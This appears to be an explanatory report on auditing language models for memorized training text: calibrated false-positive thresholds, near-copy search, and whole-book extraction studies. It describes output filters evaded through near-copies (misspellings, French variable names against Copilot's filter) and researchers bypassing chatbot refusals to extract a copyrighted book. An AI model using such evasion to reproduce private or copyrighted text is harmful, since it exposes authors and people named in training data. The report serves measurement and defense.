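With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. If a test passage were unseen text of the same kind, it would be equally likely to land anywhere in a ranking of all 5,001, so its chance of landing in the top five would be 5 in 5,001, or just under 0.1%. With fewer than 999 controls, no passage could pass at a 0.1% rate, because unseen text would rank first more than 0.1% of the time.

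This rate is an average over all the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. For any one set of 5,000 controls, the true rate will usually be between 0.03% and 0.2%. The average rate also applies to each passage separately, so an audit of 5,000 passages the model had never seen would wrongly flag about five of them.

#### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 control passages from later entries. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the continuation was 10 or 50 tokens. The last row of the table gives the share of training passages above the threshold, minus the false-positive rate.

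| Result | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed with greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate, based on the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Estimated share memorized at that threshold | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For 10-token continuations, the false-positive rate is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate of 7.54%. An auditor who tested only training passages would have attributed the full 7.54% to memorization. The 50-token test finds fewer exact completions but more evidence of memorization. Unseen text almost never has a high probability over 50 tokens, so even a very low probability can indicate that the model memorized a passage.

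#### Results for whole books

A single book has no larger population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues paired four books in Llama 3.1's training data with control books by the same authors, published after the training data ended. They set each threshold at the highest probability of any 50-token continuation in the control book, after removing quotations from older works. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

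For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. A continuation with a probability of $10^{-20}$ would therefore be strong evidence of memorization, even though nobody could expect to see the model generate it. If the probability were $10^{-21}$, the model would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of generating the continuation at least once. At 1,000 attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

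By this test, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in continuations that the model had at least a 95% chance of producing word for word within 100,000 attempts. For *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, the test found essentially no memorization.

Cooper and colleagues call a passage extractably memorized only if it passes the threshold and is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. An audit should report both results, because passing the threshold is relevant to whether the model's weights contain the text, while the chance of the text appearing in realistic use is relevant to whether users will see it.

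### Counting near-copies

If a model reproduces a letter with one comma changed, a test for exact matches would count the output as safe, even though it still exposes the person who wrote the letter. In 2022, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues found up to twice as many memorized passages when they also accepted close matches (*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*). They warned that their similarity score could miss passages a reader would recognize as copies and count others that a reader would not.

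#### Why output filters give false reassurance

Ippolito and colleagues also built an output filter that checked every new token and blocked it if it would complete a short sequence from the training data. The filter prevented exact copying, but the model then produced near-copies by misspelling words, changing punctuation or replacing "and" with "&".

They also tested the filter that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, used to block matches of about 150 characters. The filter stopped a well-known function from appearing in its original form, but Copilot reproduced the function when the prompt used French variable names.

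An auditor should test the model both with and without its filter, and count near-copies in both tests. A developer who publishes the weights can't rely on a filter, because anyone running the model can leave it out.

#### Searching for near-copies

Adding up the probabilities of all near-copies is much harder than calculating the probability of one exact continuation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two replaced tokens. Sampling avoids listing them, but reliably estimating a total probability of 0.001 would take about 100,000 samples per passage.

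Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, reduced the computation needed to about that of generating 20 samples. At each step, their software extends each partial continuation with each of the 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step, it keeps all the results, up to 800, and adds up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the original.

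The total is a lower bound because the search may discard some near-copies. The search works well for memorized text because a 50-token continuation can reach a probability of 0.001 only if its tokens have an average probability of about 0.87. Almost every token is therefore at or near the top of the model's ranking, and those are the tokens the search explores.

The table shows the share of Wikipedia passages that the researchers could extract from OLMo 2 32B. The second row counts a passage if its probability is at least 0.001.

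| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of the continuation | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test found less than a quarter of the passages that the near-copy search found. Rates for later Wikipedia text stayed close to zero, so predictable text can't explain much of the difference.

Counting near-copies can also raise the estimated risk for an individual passage. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the most probable continuation from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the standard test counted the passage as not extracted. The model had a 14% probability of generating the exact continuation, but at least a 72% probability of generating either that or a near-copy.

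In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 1,606 passages from the same book passed the 0.001 cut-off only when near-copies counted. The model could not reproduce 1,289 of these exactly under the sampling settings. Across all 1,606, the probability of a near-copy averaged 8.6%. Cooper and colleagues suggest that some of the near-copies may come from training on several editions of the book. If so, near-duplicates that survive deduplication can make a model's copies less exact and therefore harder for the standard test to detect.

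### What tests of whole books have found

Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study of 200 books and 14 open models found that most models had memorized little of most books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B could complete about 0.6% of passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But some books could be extracted almost entirely in 50-token pieces.

| Book | Share extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts |
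|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | About 96% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Under 0.4% |

The researchers then tried to generate the whole Harry Potter book. They started with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly gave the model its own output to continue, adding only the chapter numbers. The result was nearly identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They could recover few of the other books this way.

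In January 2026, *Extracting books from production language models* described tests in which researchers asked four commercial models to continue the opening of a book and then to keep going. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their refusals. According to the technology news site heise's *Autocomplete*, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4% from GPT-4.1.

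These scores reflect both how much a model memorized and how well it refuses. GPT-4.1 started refusing, so its low score doesn't show that its weights contain less of the book. All four companies have since released newer models, and the figures may not apply to them.

#### Whether copy count explains which books leak

Duplication clearly explains some of the extracted passages. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, could complete four short sections of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These sections were widely copied quotations, including text from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The largest models in the study had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that appear on many websites.

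It is less clear why models memorize some books from beginning to end. The most extractable books are often very popular, so a training corpus could contain several editions and many long excerpts of them. But quotations on ordinary websites are probably not the main source. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) searched two web corpora with more than 8 trillion tokens for text extracted from commercial models. About 61% of the extracted passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, had no exact match. Yet 80 of the 81 books tested were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirate library.

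Exact matching would miss edited quotations, so the true share from the web could be higher. Cooper and colleagues also criticize this study, among others, for counting matches too short to prove memorization, but this matters less for the passages of more than 150 words.

If different developers used similar collections of books, the number of copies can't fully explain how much of a book a model memorizes. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49% of *The Alchemist*, while similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba could reproduce 4% and 6%. The number of training passes, the mix of other text or the number of copies could account for the gap. Researchers would need to count the copies of each book in each training corpus to find out, but the developers haven't published those corpora.

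### What can mislead an auditor

Short passages are a problem even with careful scoring. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares the probability of a continuation after its real prompt with its average probability after 5,000 random prompts. If the two are similar, the continuation is probably common text. For four-token names, up to 90% of the cases an ordinary test would classify as memorized failed this check. Many were names of politicians, celebrities or countries.

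This check is useful when no matched controls exist, but it has no guaranteed false-positive rate. It can also misclassify duplicated text as common text, because training on many copies may make a passage more probable after any prompt. For a short secret with a fixed format, such as a phone number, comparing the real number with other possible numbers, as in the canary tests, works better.

A prompt can also give away the answer. Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages included in the prompt. It repeated 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of unseen ones, so the high rate did not come from memorization. They also used a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a given sentence. With a slightly relaxed criterion, it found prompts for both a famous hockey quotation and a basketball player's remark from 2026, years after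 the model was trained. The prompt for the remark contained several of its words.

Badly matched controls can distort the threshold in either direction. If the controls are harder to predict than the test passages, the threshold will be too low and the test will flag ordinary text. If some controls contain training text, the threshold will be too high. In the Wikipedia test, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cut-off date. Removing those 12 controls raised the estimated share of memorized 50-token passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. A publication date after training therefore doesn't prove that a control is unseen.

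Failure to extract a passage doesn't prove that it can't be extracted. The attack may have used too short a prompt, too few attempts or the wrong part of the document. Later training can also make memorized text extractable. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuning commercial models on one author's books made them recite books by unrelated authors. Developers who let customers fine-tune a model, or who publish its weights, should repeat the audit on fine-tuned versions.

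### Reporting the results and tracing the leaks

A single average can hide serious leaks. In the Enron study, attackers recovered about 2% of all the email addresses, but 27% of those that occurred at least 50 times. An audit report should therefore give separate results for each band of copy counts, and for each kind of sensitive text. For each group, it should include:

- the number of passages and controls tested
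- the share of passages above the calibrated threshold, with the false-positive rate
- the share that users could extract within a stated number of attempts, both exactly and as near-copies
- the prompt lengths, sampling settings and allowed number of edits

The auditor should then search the corpus for the source of each leaked passage, since a leak may reveal copies that deduplication missed. In *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the developers prompted a multilingual model with the first half of each of 965 training documents and compared its output with the second half. Most continuations were very different from the originals, but one of the documents they flagged was a long medical text in Estonian. They found it three times in the Estonian data and twice in a collection of translated texts, and the corpus also contained versions in other languages.
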